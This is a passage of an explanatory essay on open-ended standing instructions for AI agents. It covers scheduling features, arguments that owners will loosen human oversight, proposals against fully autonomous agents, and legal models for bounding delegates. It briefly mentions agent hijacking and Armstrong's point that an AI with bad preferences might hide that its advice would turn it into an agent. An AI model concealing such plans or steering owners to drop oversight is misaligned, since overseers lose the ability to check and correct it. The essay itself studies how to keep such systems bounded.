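# Open-ended standing instructions for AI services, and whether their limits can hold

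## How a standing instruction differs from a request

A standing instruction keeps an AI system acting until someone withdraws it, without a new request for each task. For example, "Write this month's supplier report" is a request, while "Run the shop at a profit" is a standing instruction. Early users of language models mostly made requests, and after answering, the model did nothing more until they came back. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and several open-source projects offer software that accepts standing instructions too, so a model can work overnight on a goal its user typed once, weeks earlier.

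Suppose a shop owner gives both instructions to the same model. In law and economics, she is called the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The agent here is the model together with the software that lets it read files, send messages and pay bills. Her *mandate* is the authority she gives the agent: its goal, scope, duration, resources and constraints. *Scope* is the set of actions and resources the mandate covers. The model's training and skills are the same in both cases, and only the mandate changes.

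The report is a *bounded service*, meaning that the system delivers a specified result within a set time and with set resources, then stops. The idea owes much to the engineer Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which models advanced AI as a collection of such services. The glossary of LessWrong, a forum with a long history of writing on AI risk, contrasts such a service with a general AI agent that "carries out open-ended goals over an unbounded period of time". "Run the shop at a profit" is an *open-ended mandate* in that sense, because there is no point at which it is complete.

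### The three bounds that disappear

The owner hardly has to think about limits when she asks for the report. The model reads forty invoices, totals them by supplier, writes four pages and returns control to her, perhaps ten minutes later. She pays for the computing time, and the model needs no money of its own. If the report is poor, she says so, and her complaint is a new request.

No result completes the shop instruction. After a profitable October, it still applies in November. Delivering the report completed the request for it and gave the owner a natural point to review the work and decide whether she wanted more. The shop instruction has no such point, so she has to create one.

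The shop instruction also has no end date unless the owner adds one, such as "until 31 December". So if she forgets about both tasks, she gets no more supplier reports, but the agent keeps ordering stock for the shop.

The limit on resources disappears less visibly, because revenue can replace the budget as the agent spends it. Suppose the owner puts €1,000 into an account for the agent. If *B* is the balance, *s* the month's spending and *r* the month's revenue, then

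*B*(next month) = *B*(this month) − *s* + *r*.

As long as revenue keeps up with spending, the balance never runs out. Leaving debts aside, the €1,000 limits how much of the owner's own money the agent can lose, but not how much it can spend over time. If the agent puts its whole balance into stock each month and sells the stock for 10 percent more, after twelve months it will have placed orders worth about €21,400 and will hold about €3,140, although the owner authorized €1,000 only once. To cap spending per month or per year, she needed to write a separate rule.

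A mandate can lose one bound and keep the others. If the owner asks for the supplier report every month, each run still has a result and a predictable cost, but the series has no end. The total cost keeps growing, at a rate the owner can work out in advance. OpenAI's help page *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* gives a similar example, a recurring birthday reminder set to "Never end". OpenAI still limits such tasks in other ways. Pro users can have at most 15 active at once, recurring tasks can run no more than once an hour, and OpenAI automatically pauses some inactive tasks.

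A business mandate can also keep all three bounds. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes a small online company that an AI agent operates with $100 on a prepaid card, a 60-day limit and a finishing line of $10,000 in revenue. The instruction "run the shop at a profit" has no such budget, deadline or finishing line. The account is the project's own, without outside verification, and revenue was zero by the second day.

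### What a mandate records

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, September 2026) offers a definition of a mandate that can be used to compare the two instructions. It defines a mandate as a record of what the agent may do on the principal's behalf, with entries for goal, scope, duration, risk tolerance and constraints. The principal's own act must create the record, and the principal must be able to revoke it. The definition is deliberately broad. A thermostat's setpoint counts as a minimal mandate, since the person who sets it gives the device a task and can change or clear it at will, but a setting that only adjusts a service the maker already provides does not count.

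| Entry | "Write this month's supplier report" | "Run the shop at a profit" |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | One document | Profit, for as long as the shop trades |
| Scope | Read invoices, write a file | Whatever running a shop takes: ordering, pricing, advertising, paying |
| Duration | Ends on delivery | Blank |
| Risk tolerance | Rarely matters, as the owner reads the report before acting on it | Blank |
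| Constraints | Few needed | Blank |

Ferreira's list has no separate entry for money, so a budget belongs among the constraints. In Ferreira's example, a principal tells an agent to "take care of my travel," and the resulting mandate includes a cap on spending and a ban on unconfirmed bookings.

The agent fills in whatever the owner leaves unspecified. Ferreira describes a translation step in which the agent turns the mandate into intentions (what to pursue), policy (what it may do) and a profile (what should matter, and how much). The agent can misread the principal at this step, and any misreading affects everything it does afterwards. With the report, the owner discovers a misreading when she opens the file. With the shop, she has to infer from logs and outcomes how the agent read her instruction, while the agent keeps acting on that reading. Ferreira's paper is theoretical and reports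 no experiments, so it provides no evidence of how often such misreadings occur.

Revoking a mandate ends the agent's authority to act for the principal, whereas shutting the agent down ends its operation. Different parties can hold these two powers, for example when a software vendor runs an agent on a customer's behalf.

### Keeping a condition, reaching a target, maximizing a quantity

Whether a standing instruction gives an agent a reason to gather resources depends on the kind of goal it contains.

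Some goals require the agent to maintain a condition, as a thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees. In the shop, the agent might order 40 kilograms of coffee beans whenever stock falls below 20 kilograms. Such a goal is never finished, but it can be satisfied. When the shop has 35 kilograms, the agent has nothing to do, and a larger warehouse would not make it more successful.

Other goals have a target at which the agent should stop, such as "build up a reserve of €10,000". The agent may work for months and need money along the way, but once the reserve exists, more resources do nothing for the goal. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, offers this kind of goal as a feature. *Using Goals in Codex* explains that an ordinary prompt is an instruction to do the next thing, while a Goal is an instruction to keep working until some outcome is true. One of its examples is to bring the response time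 of a checkout page below 120 milliseconds on a named benchmark, with the correctness tests still passing. If the agent reduces the time from 180 to 135 milliseconds, the Goal stays active. The agent also stops if it reaches a budget limit, which OpenAI distinguishes from finishing.

Maximizing has no such point. If the instruction is "make as much profit as possible", a higher profit is always better. The agent therefore has a reason to acquire any resource that would add more profit than it costs, such as stock, capital, computing time or a second shop. Returns do diminish, because a corner shop can sell only so much coffee in its neighbourhood, but an agent free to open a web shop or enter another trade can get round that limit. OpenAI advises against Goals with a vague finish line and gives "Improve performance" as a weak example. Read literally, that goal has the same defect as the profit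 instruction, since no response time is ever good enough.

Wording can turn a modest goal into a maximizing one. "Never run out of beans" can be read as a simple rule for reordering stock, or as an instruction to make the chance of a shortage as small as possible. On the second reading, the agent always has a reason to rent another warehouse, because each one lowers that chance a little. If the mandate accepts a 1 percent chance of a shortage, the agent has no reason to add more once it reaches that level. The risk tolerance set in a mandate therefore directly affects how much the agent has reason to acquire.

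Taken literally, any profit above zero would satisfy the instruction "Run the shop at a profit", but many people would read it as "make as much profit as you can". Ferreira proposes that when two permitted actions both satisfy the mandate adequately, the agent should prefer the one with the smaller footprint, counting the changes it makes, the resources it uses, how hard it is to reverse and the burden it leaves behind. Under this rule, doing more than the task warranted counts as a loss. The rule would work well for the shop if the agent can tell from the mandate what is adequate. It can't do so if the owner writes "maximize returns", because that instruction sets no threshold.

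### How a model that only answers prompts comes to run unattended

A language model takes in text, produces text and then does nothing until the next prompt. To run unattended, it relies on ordinary software around it to supply a timer, a stored goal, notes carried between sessions, and tools.

In the shop, a timer might fire at eight in the morning. The software then opens a session and inserts the owner's stored instruction where a user's message would go. The model has no memory of yesterday, so it reads a file of notes from an earlier session, which records that beans were ordered on Monday and that the supplier is running late. It calls one tool to fetch the overnight sales and another to place an order, adds a line to the notes, and ends its turn. Half an hour later the timer fires again. Each session answers a prompt much like any other session, except that nobody has just typed the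 prompt.

AutoGPT, an open-source program released in March 2023, made the looping arrangement widely known. The user typed a goal once, and the program had OpenAI's GPT-4 propose and carry out one step after another towards it.

The open-source agent program OpenClaw now includes a timer of this sort as standard. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the program starts a turn every 30 minutes by default (every hour with some Anthropic logins) and sends the model a stored prompt, word for word, as the user's message. The default prompt points the model to a checklist file and asks for a fixed reply if nothing needs attention. The software discards that reply, so the model can run dozens of times a day without the owner seeing anything. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar command for the Hermes agent that sends one recurring instruction as a normal user turn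 whenever the session is idle and the interval has passed.

Stored text can change over time or contain errors. OpenClaw's checklist is an ordinary file that the model can rewrite if the user asks, and OpenClaw suggests a line users can add to the prompt so that the model replaces the list whenever it goes stale. After a few revisions, the goal that starts each session is partly in the model's own words. According to the log at Running Unattended, whose agent remembers only what is in its text files, the agent's memory had 218 lines and errors in two places. In a later session, the agent has no other memory to check them against.

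### Claude Code and OpenClaw

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, offers several ways to keep a model working, each with different limits. The most durable is the cloud scheduled task, which Anthropic describes as a saved prompt with code repositories, connections to outside services such as Slack, and one or more triggers. A trigger can be a set time, a call from another program, or an event on the code-hosting site GitHub. The task runs on Anthropic's computers, so it can run while the user's laptop is closed, and it normally starts a new session each time. A one-off task turns off after it runs, while a recurring task continues until the user pauses or deletes it, or until something it depends on lapses.

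The user sets the scope of a scheduled task by selecting its repositories, network access and service connections. All the user's existing service connections are included unless the user removes them, and the model can both read and write through them. Runs count against the subscription's usage limit. Once the limit is reached, further runs fail until the allowance resets, unless the customer has turned on usage credits, in which case the work continues at a metered price. Anthropic has the model treat the saved prompt as its assignment, but the prompt cannot serve as the user's live consent to a particular action during the run. This fits Ferreira's distinction between an instruction, which calls for action now, and a standing rule, which authorizes action without commanding it at that moment.

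A lighter command, `/loop`, repeats a prompt inside an open session. If the user sets no interval, the model chooses when to run the prompt again, between one minute and one hour later, and it can end the loop when it judges the task complete. Anthropic makes these recurring tasks expire after seven days to limit how long a forgotten loop can run.

Anthropic's `/goal` stores a completion condition. After each turn, a second, smaller model reads the conversation and judges the condition met, not yet met or impossible. A verdict of "not yet met" starts another turn without a prompt from the user. The judging model cannot open files or run commands, so it depends on what the working model has shown. The user can limit turns or time by writing the limit into the condition, for example "or stop after 20 turns", and the same judging model decides whether the agent has reached it.

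OpenClaw comes closer to an open-ended mandate. Its *Standing orders* lets users give an agent "permanent operating authority" over defined programs of work. The opening example, "You own the weekly report," makes a report a standing duty. Each program has a scope, triggers, approval gates (actions that need a human's sign-off) and rules for when to stop and ask. The software loads the standing orders from a text file at every session. *Standing orders* warns against granting broad authority on the first day and tells users to write down what the agent must not do. Its template has no entry for an end date or a total budget.

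Both makers also explain how to widen the limits they recommend. Anthropic tells users who want a loop to run longer than seven days to cancel and recreate it, or to move the work to durable scheduling. OpenClaw advises starting with narrow authority and expanding it as trust builds. In its social-media example, the owner reviews every post for the first 30 days, after which the agent has standing approval. A sensible manager might treat a new employee similarly, but the example doesn't mention checking how the posts turned out before giving that approval. Whether limits on result, time and resources hold may therefore depend on the principal as well as the designer, because an agent is more useful when it never has to stop and ask.

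## The view that principals will loosen the bounds

A designer can build a service that stops once it has delivered a result, but the person who uses it can put it on a timer, connect it to her bank account or tell it to stop asking before it acts. Several writers on AI risk expect even careful principals to loosen the bounds in this way. They argue that a system that acts is worth more to its principal than one that only advises.

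### Human approval as the slowest step

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern gives the fullest version of the argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Despite the title, much of the essay is about what people want. A *tool AI* produces information and a human decides whether to act on it, while an *agent AI* acts on its own. Gwern traces the idea of a tool AI to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who raised it in 2011. Karnofsky described both kinds as programs that first calculate which action would score best on some measure. A tool then displays the answer, as Google Maps displays a route, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky found this reassuring because programmers can set almost any such system to display its answer and stop. But it also means that an owner can turn a tool into an agent by changing only the last step.

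A principal's reason to loosen the bounds is that humans are slow. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a decision takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster. Gwern's example is a high-frequency trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay. However good the program becomes, it can trade at most twice as fast as it does now. A firm in that market can't accept such a handicap, so it keeps few people in the process, and when something goes wrong they may not find the fault before the losses mount. Gwern explains the heavy losses at the trading firm Knight Capital this way.

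Human attention can be scarce even where a delay of a few seconds doesn't matter. According to Gwern, the US Air Force found it extremely difficult to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and there were signs that the overseers were starting to approve decisions without scrutinizing them.

The overseer may also stop adding anything. In "advanced chess", a human and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans mostly picked among the programs' suggestions. By around 2007, Gwern writes, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes as trivial as a misclick. People who rarely make decisions themselves also lose the skill to check them, like drivers who follow GPS directions. Chess suits this argument unusually well, since every game has a clear result and the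 programs had become stronger than any human player. A shopkeeper's veto of a stock order is much harder to identify as a mistake.

Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there".

### What it costs to review 400 decisions a day

A corner shop's owner can usually check every decision the business produces, but an online retailer's agent may make too many for that. Suppose it makes 400 a day, such as refunds, reorders and price changes, and a person needs two minutes to review each one. (All figures here are illustrative.) Reviewing them all would take 13.3 hours, so the owner must either hire help or stop reading properly. If 5 percent of the decisions involve more than $100 and she reviews only those, she can check all 20 in 40 minutes.

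That threshold frees 12 hours and 40 minutes a day. Dropping approval would free only another 40 minutes, and she would lose her check on the largest sums. So the pressure Gwern describes is real, but an approval threshold relieves most of it without ending approval. If 5 percent of decisions were still large, the business could grow twelvefold, to 4,800 decisions a day, before reviews filled an eight-hour day.

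The owner can also work out where to put the threshold. If a reviewer's time costs $30 an hour, each review costs $1. Let *e* be the chance that the agent's decision is wrong, *c* the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and *L* the loss it would otherwise cause. A review is worth its cost when

*e* × *c* × *L* > $1.

If the agent is wrong 2 percent of the time and the reviewer catches half its errors, a review is worth its cost when the possible loss exceeds $100. If the agent's error rate falls to 0.2 percent, that threshold rises to $1,000. The threshold also rises if the reviewer gets worse. At the original error rate, it is $500 for a reviewer who is out of practice and catches one error in ten.

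A sensible owner therefore keeps raising the threshold as the agent improves and her own judgement fades. But as long as she catches some errors and doesn't introduce others, there is always a sum large enough to justify two minutes of her time. Removing her entirely makes sense only if her interventions do more harm than good, as in Gwern's account of chess, or if the delay costs more than the errors she would catch. For example, a $5,000 order that comes up at two in the morning has to wait until she wakes, and by then a rival whose agent needs no approval may have taken the stock.

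A threshold based on money also has gaps. The 380 decisions below it can together commit up to $38,000 a day, so the owner needs a separate limit on the total. The sum can also be a poor guide to the damage, since an $8 refund may come with a message that promises the same refund to every customer.

### Learning by acting

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose what to learn from and seek out data it lacks, instead of relying, as a tool does, on the data people give it.

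Suppose a wholesale customer has a top price somewhere between $0 and $100, and always buys at or below it. A system that has only records of past offers, at prices nobody chose for this purpose, needs roughly 100 of them to find the top price to within about a dollar. A system that can set the price itself offers $50, then $75 or $25 depending on the answer, and halves the remaining range each time. Seven offers narrow the range to less than a dollar, because 2⁷ is 128. In general, reducing the error to ε takes on the order of 1/ε examples for the passive learner and log(1/ε) for the active learner. Gwern cites this result for a toy problem, and real customers are less consistent. For the design of experiments more broadly, he cites possible gains of 50 percent or more over spreading the tests evenly.

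His best-known case is AlphaGo, the Go program. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, then played against itself and went from professional to superhuman level, partly by exploring positions that appeared in none of the games in its data. YouTube provides a commercial case. It replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions. The new system took into account how a recommendation would affect what viewers did later. In a 2019 talk, the project's lead author called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. The improvement was by YouTube's own measures, which are the ones that matter to a principal deciding whether to switch.

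Gwern gives a short proof that an agent need never do worse than a tool. An agent can always choose to act as a tool by only reporting its findings, so it can do as well as a tool where acting doesn't help and better where it does. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn which situation it is in. In a business, the owner pays for the mistakes the agent makes while learning.

Many of Gwern's examples require nothing from the owner. His "actions" include a neural network choosing which parts of its input to concentrate on, or how long to keep computing. A model can do both while it writes a supplier report. The owner gives up a bound only when the system needs something of hers, such as real prices to vary or money for more computing time. Even then the work can be a bounded service, since the pricing experiment ends after seven offers. An open-ended mandate becomes attractive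 when the answer keeps changing and the owner would rather not reorder the same experiment every month.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that most of an AI system's intelligence comes from acting. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), he treats a language model as a source of intelligence that many different agents can use. Asked about Gwern's essay, Barak answered that tools and agents are more a matter of specialization than competition. Developers build a model like GPT-3.5 mainly by training it to predict existing text, which they can do on an enormous scale because the model never has to act and wait for a result. Barak says this stage takes 99.9 percent of the computation, and a light "adapter" then turns the model into a chatbot or an agent.

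Barak's reply is stronger on intelligence than on economics. He accepts that people will build agents and find them useful, and he doesn't claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits. The 99.9 percent figure is also dated, because developers have put much more computation into reinforcement learning since 2023. If Barak is right, an owner could also loosen a bound more easily, since she could change the instructions to the system she has instead of buying another. He points out in *GPT as an Intelligence Forklift* that people can turn GPT into an agent with a little more training, or simply by prompting it.

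Barak also expects that an AI's long stretches of independent work would consist of pieces that each make progress a human can follow, much as a self-driving car would get from New York to Los Angeles in a series of short drives. If he is right, the owner of a standing agent would still have natural points at which to check on it, though she would have to choose to do so.

### When the best advice is to hand over control

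An owner might also turn her AI tool into an agent because the tool recommends it. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, makes this argument in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose she asks the tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources she controls, which include her money, her contacts and the AI itself. If the AI is very capable, a plan that uses her resources well will rely heavily on it. Armstrong concludes that for almost any goal the best plan is "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", and that the smarter the AI is, the better this plan becomes.

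The plan can be less blunt. If a shop owner asks how to waste less milk, the model might advise her to link the till to the ordering system and let the model adjust the order each night, which may well be correct advice. Armstrong adds that an AI with badly programmed preferences might conceal that its plan would turn it into an agent, but the argument is just as strong if the AI is honest.

A commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task and then stop would not create an agent, because the agent would keep acting. Armstrong replied that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop doesn't prevent the tool from suggesting a plan that turns it into an agent. The tool stops, and then the owner carries out the plan. The objection is stronger when the human has specified the whole task, such as making a million paperclips, than when she has asked for ideas.

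Armstrong calls his example a toy and leaves open how far it applies to real systems. The result depends largely on how the owner ranks plans. If she counts loss of control against a plan, or asks only for plans she can carry out herself, handing the work to the AI may no longer rank highest. Few people would think to add either condition to a simple question like the one about milk.

Another commenter asked how to keep humans from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". The threshold calculation shows how this could happen to a careful owner. She starts with the supplier report. In spring she lets the model draft orders, and by summer it places those under $100 without asking. By winter it has a good record, so she raises the limit to $1,000. Each change passes the test of whether a review is worth its cost, but she never asks herself whether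 she wants a system that runs the shop until further notice.

### From good advice to "maximise shareholder value"

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, applied similar reasoning to the head of a company in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler about bounded services. He imagines a chief executive who gets strategic advice from one AI and has another carry it out. Ngo sees no reason to keep her once she can't improve on the work of either AI. The separate services then merge into one system that makes decisions and acts on them, and someone may well give it an unbounded goal like "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

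Drexler expects little demand for such unified systems, because a collection of services could do the same work at least as well. Ngo doubts that many complex tasks divide so neatly. To write his comments, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how one service could do the understanding while another did the writing. Many services would also need the same abilities, so it would be more efficient to build one system that has them all, especially if it can learn new tasks without retraining. Ngo concludes that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weaker ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

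Ngo later restated the disagreement in a comment that the blog Astral Codex Ten featured in *Open Thread 208*. He wrote that Drexler focuses mainly on modularity, whereas he himself expects unified systems with general intelligence. Today's general-purpose models partly support his view, since the same model can write the supplier report and run the shop. But his forecast is about how people will build the system, so an owner who accepts it can still give a unified system a bounded mandate with an end date.

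Besides improving on advice, his chief executive can change the goal or close the business, and she needn't be the better strategist to do either. Such decisions are rare. An owner who spends an hour a month deciding whether to renew her agent's authority spends far less time than one who approves its actions for 13.3 hours a day. Drexler also argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems. Efficiency is therefore a strong reason to stop approving routine decisions but only a weak reason to remove the end date.

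A better reason to want an open-ended mandate is that many owners care more about money than about any particular result. Drexler holds that general agents offer no compelling value beyond what services can provide. One of his readers objected that services may do everything the productive economy needs, but not everything wanted by an individual who would like more money. An agent she could tell to earn money, with little or no supervision, would be enormously valuable to her. With services, she has to know what to order, whether a market survey, a product design or an advertisement, while the agent would work that out for her. Gwern makes the same point about investing, arguing that people want "a money pump spitting cash at us" rather than excellent advice on which stock to buy.

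A bounded service can't fully meet that wish, because specifying a result requires some of the thinking the owner hoped to hand over. She could still give the agent a year and a fixed budget, and review the accounts before renewing. The objection also depends on the agent earning money reliably when nobody is watching. If it loses money, she has good reason to keep the budget small.

### The proposal not to build fully autonomous agents

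Owners with good reasons to loosen the bounds are unlikely to hold back because someone asks them to. Some researchers would therefore prefer that developers didn't build the most autonomous systems. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risks to people increase as users cede more control. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) followed five months later, with a similar position in its title.

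Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, sort systems into five levels. The shop examples below are this report's own illustrations.

| Level | What the model controls | Example in a shop |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in how the program runs | Rewords a sales summary |
| Router | Which of several set paths the program takes | Sends a message to refunds or to orders |
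| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what details | Fills in the supplier and quantity on an order |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and whether to continue | Checks stock, orders, checks again |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writes and runs its own ordering program |

To compare the levels, they reviewed product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and research on agents, and considered how more autonomy would affect values such as accuracy, consistency and safety. For example, an inaccurate model at the tool-call level picks the wrong tool, and in a multi-step agent each error can feed into the next. They also worry about hijacking, in which a malicious outsider instructs an agent to send out confidential information, and about people trusting unsafe systems. They grant that autonomy has benefits, since an agent could save its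 user time or help a blind person on a busy staircase. They recommend semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control. Their comparison is qualitative, so it gives reasons to expect more risk at higher levels but no estimate of how much more.

The top level of Mitchell and colleagues' scale has little to do with whether an instruction is open-ended. An agent that ran a shop for ten years with fixed tools for ordering, pricing and paying would count as a multi-step agent, and their proposal would allow it. A model that writes and runs a short script to total forty invoices would be at the top level, because it creates and runs new code, even though it finishes in ten minutes. They also give a narrower definition, under which a fully autonomous system writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints". That definition would still permit the shop agent, and would probably exempt the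 invoice script if it ran in a confined environment.

Getting everyone to comply is also a problem. In 2019, Ngo warned against relying on global coordination to keep people from building unbounded optimizers, because coordination is hard and humans are generally bad at it. Customers could also get around a rule for developers, since they can add a timer and a stored goal to a model that its developer sold for answering questions. A ban could still be useful. Even Gwern concedes that regulation might stop the adoption of agents in some settings, and a ban that some developers ignored could still keep the most autonomous systems away from the customers of those who complied.

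Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the risks of the semi-autonomous alternative depend partly on how the human is involved. If a rule required the retailer to approve all 400 of her agent's daily decisions and she had an hour a day to do it, she could give each one nine seconds. If the rule covered only the 20 largest, she could give each one three minutes.

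## The view that law already shows how to bound a delegate

A retailer who can't review 400 decisions a day has the same problem as the owners who left shops, ships and estates to other people long before software could run a shop. Courts had to decide how far those people could go. Noam Kolt, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, applies that experience to AI in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). He imagines a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction leaves out which platform to use, which customers to approach and how to advertise, so the agent has to use its discretion. Kolt finds that agency law, the law of people who act for others, describes this situation well, but he doubts that its usual remedies will work on a program.

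### Actual authority, apparent authority and ratification

The standard summary of US agency law is the *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts cite it, though it is not a statute. The Restatement says an agent has *actual authority* to do something if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. A manager told to "run the shop at a profit" therefore has actual authority to reorder coffee without being told to, but would struggle to argue that he reasonably believed he could sell the building.

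*Apparent authority* depends on what an outsider reasonably believes, again because of something the principal said or did. Suppose the owner introduces her new manager to a coffee supplier and privately tells him never to order more than $1,000 of stock without asking her. He orders $4,000 of beans. He had no actual authority, but the supplier didn't know about the limit and had good reason to think a shop manager could place such an order, so the owner has to pay. Alexi's *Contract Formation* explains that the manager had the power to bind her, though he had no right to disregard her instructions. She can sue him for the breach. If he can't pay, the loss falls on her rather than the supplier, perhaps because she was better placed to find out whether he could be trusted.

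Even if she hides her involvement and the supplier thinks the manager is buying for himself, she can't rely on a private instruction that gave him less authority than a supplier would normally expect him to have.

Suppose the supplier knew about the $1,000 limit and shipped the beans anyway. The owner can refuse the order. But if the beans sell well and she decides to keep the deal, she *ratifies* it, and the law then treats the manager as though he had authority all along. DeMott, in *Ratification*, describes this as a unilateral expression of assent by the principal. DeMott was responsible for drafting the Restatement as its Reporter, yet she calls the doctrine "somewhat ragged from the perspective of theory".

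Ratification can also weaken a limit for the future. If the owner pays for three oversized orders without complaint, the manager may reasonably conclude that she no longer minds. Since actual authority depends on his reasonable belief, his authority has then grown even though no one rewrote the instruction.

A manager's authority can end in several ways even if it has no end date. The owner can generally revoke it at any time, even if she promised not to. It also ends when circumstances change so much that the manager should realize she would no longer want him to act. If the shop floods, for example, he should stop ordering milk. A scheduled program will stop only if the model receives information about the flood and infers that it should stop ordering. If the owner dies, the manager's authority ends once he knows of her death, but a scheduled program keeps running until somebody with access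 switches it off.

Revocation, though, takes effect only when the manager has notice of it, and his apparent authority can last even longer. A supplier who has taken his orders for years and hasn't heard about the revocation may still reasonably believe that he speaks for the shop. So the owner has to tell her suppliers as well as her manager, and it would be sensible to tell them if she shut down an AI agent that had been emailing them.

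### Acts that a power of attorney must name

Agency law leaves much to reasonable interpretation. Some US statutes are stricter about a power of attorney, the document by which a person (the principal) authorizes someone else to manage her property, often in case she becomes too ill to do it. Under section 201 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law for states to adopt, even a general grant of authority excludes certain acts unless the document expressly includes them. In Utah's version, the Utah Code's *Authority that requires specific grant* (2024), these acts include making gifts, creating or changing a trust, changing who will receive a benefit on the principal's death, and delegating the authority to someone else.

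The act's prefatory note, in a copy from the Maine Legislature, presents these exclusions as part of a trade-off. Banks and others who deal with the agent don't have to investigate him, which makes the power of attorney useful but also easier to abuse. The act therefore makes it harder to grant the powers that could drain the principal's property or disrupt her estate plans.

Naming an act does not remove every limit on it. According to the official comment in Justia's *2021 Colorado Code* (2021), authority to make gifts, if granted without further detail, is subject to default limits. Relevant considerations include taxes, the principal's eligibility for public benefits and whether she has made gifts in the past.

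When a standing instruction doesn't mention an act, an AI agent usually decides for itself whether to do it. Under section 201, an agent may not do a listed act that its instructions don't mention. A designer could copy this rule almost directly. An instruction to "run the shop" might let an AI agent order stock and set prices, but not borrow money, sign a lease, give away stock or pass its authority to another program unless the owner expressly allowed it.

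Such a list protects the owner only against dangers that somebody foresaw. Legislators chose the listed acts because they knew a good deal about how relatives empty an elderly person's accounts. People have far less experience with AI-run shops. An agent could also ruin the owner without doing anything on the list, for example by buying far more coffee than the shop can sell.

### Discretionary mandates

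Investment management offers the closest legal match to "maximize returns". Under a *discretionary mandate*, a manager buys and sells for a client without asking first, within agreed limits. This is a standing instruction, often with no end date. The client bounds it in other ways, which a shop owner could adapt (the figures are illustrative):

| Term | In an investment mandate | In a mandate to run a shop |
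|---|---|---|
| Permitted assets | Shares listed in London, with no borrowing | Food and drink for resale, with no new premises |
| Benchmark | A share index plus 1 percent a year, over three years | Last year's profit plus 5 percent |
| Risk limits | At most 5 percent of the money in one company | At most $2,000 of unsold stock in one product |
| Reporting | A quarterly statement and a warning after large losses | Monthly accounts and a warning after large losses |

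Besides measuring success, a benchmark target of 1 percent above an index shows the manager roughly how much return the client expects and, combined with the risk limits, how much risk the client will accept to get it.

It also depends on published prices, which a shop doesn't have. Anyone can look up what a portfolio of listed shares was worth last night and how the index did, but nobody publishes an index of comparable corner shops. The value of 300 kilograms of coffee to a shop depends on whether customers turn up.

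Regulators add limits that the client didn't ask for. In the United States, brokers must follow *3260. Discretionary Accounts*, a rule of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees them. Before a broker can choose trades for a customer, the customer must give a named individual written authorization, and the broker's firm must accept the account in writing. Someone at the firm must then promptly approve each discretionary order in writing, and review the account often for trading that is too large or too frequent for the customer's means.

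The firm approves an order after the broker has entered it, so the check doesn't slow the trade. This partly answers Gwern's argument that human approval is a handicap in a fast market. The firm can't prevent a bad trade this way, but it can spot a pattern of them before the customer does. Reviewing every order would still be impractical for an agent that places hundreds a day.

FINRA does not require the written authorization or the reviews when a customer orders, for example, 200 shares of a particular company and leaves the broker to choose only the time and price. This narrower discretion expires at the end of the business day on which the customer gave it, so it does not continue for weeks if she forgets the order. To extend it, she must sign and date a specific written instruction. The limit does not apply to certain institutional orders that stay open until cancelled. The rule is stricter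 than the seven-day expiry in Claude Code, because extending the discretion takes a signature.

The EU instead requires a warning. Under Article 62 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016), as reproduced by Better Regulation, a firm that manages a portfolio must tell the client when the portfolio's overall value has fallen 10 percent since the start of the reporting period, and again at each further multiple of 10 percent. The firm has until the end of the business day on which the portfolio crosses the threshold, or of the next business day if that happens on a day when markets are closed. If a client starts the quarter with €100,000, she should hear from the firm on the day her portfolio drops to €90,000.

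The calculation restarts each reporting period, so a portfolio that lost 9 percent in each of four quarters would be down 31 percent for the year without triggering a warning. The firm can also keep trading after it sends a warning, because Article 62 requires it only to inform the client, who then decides whether to step in.

Still, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2017) said that a firm and its client could not agree to a warning threshold above 10 percent. It also confirmed that year that the duty to warn covered professional clients as well as retail ones. This kind of limit directly addresses the prediction that principals will loosen the bounds, because the principal can't loosen it. Lawmakers can, however, and the United Kingdom, which had kept the rule after leaving the EU, deleted it through a statutory instrument of 2022, according to Stonehage Fleming's *Client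 Reporting Update* (2025).

### Unilever's pension fund against Merrill Lynch

A written limit may also be less clear than it looked. In 1987, Unilever's pension fund hired Mercury Asset Management, which Merrill Lynch later bought. Mark Tapley, who advised Unilever in the dispute that followed, wrote in IPE, a pension investment magazine, that the original mandate required the managers to "maximise long-term returns subject to an acceptable level of risk" and left them to decide what was acceptable.

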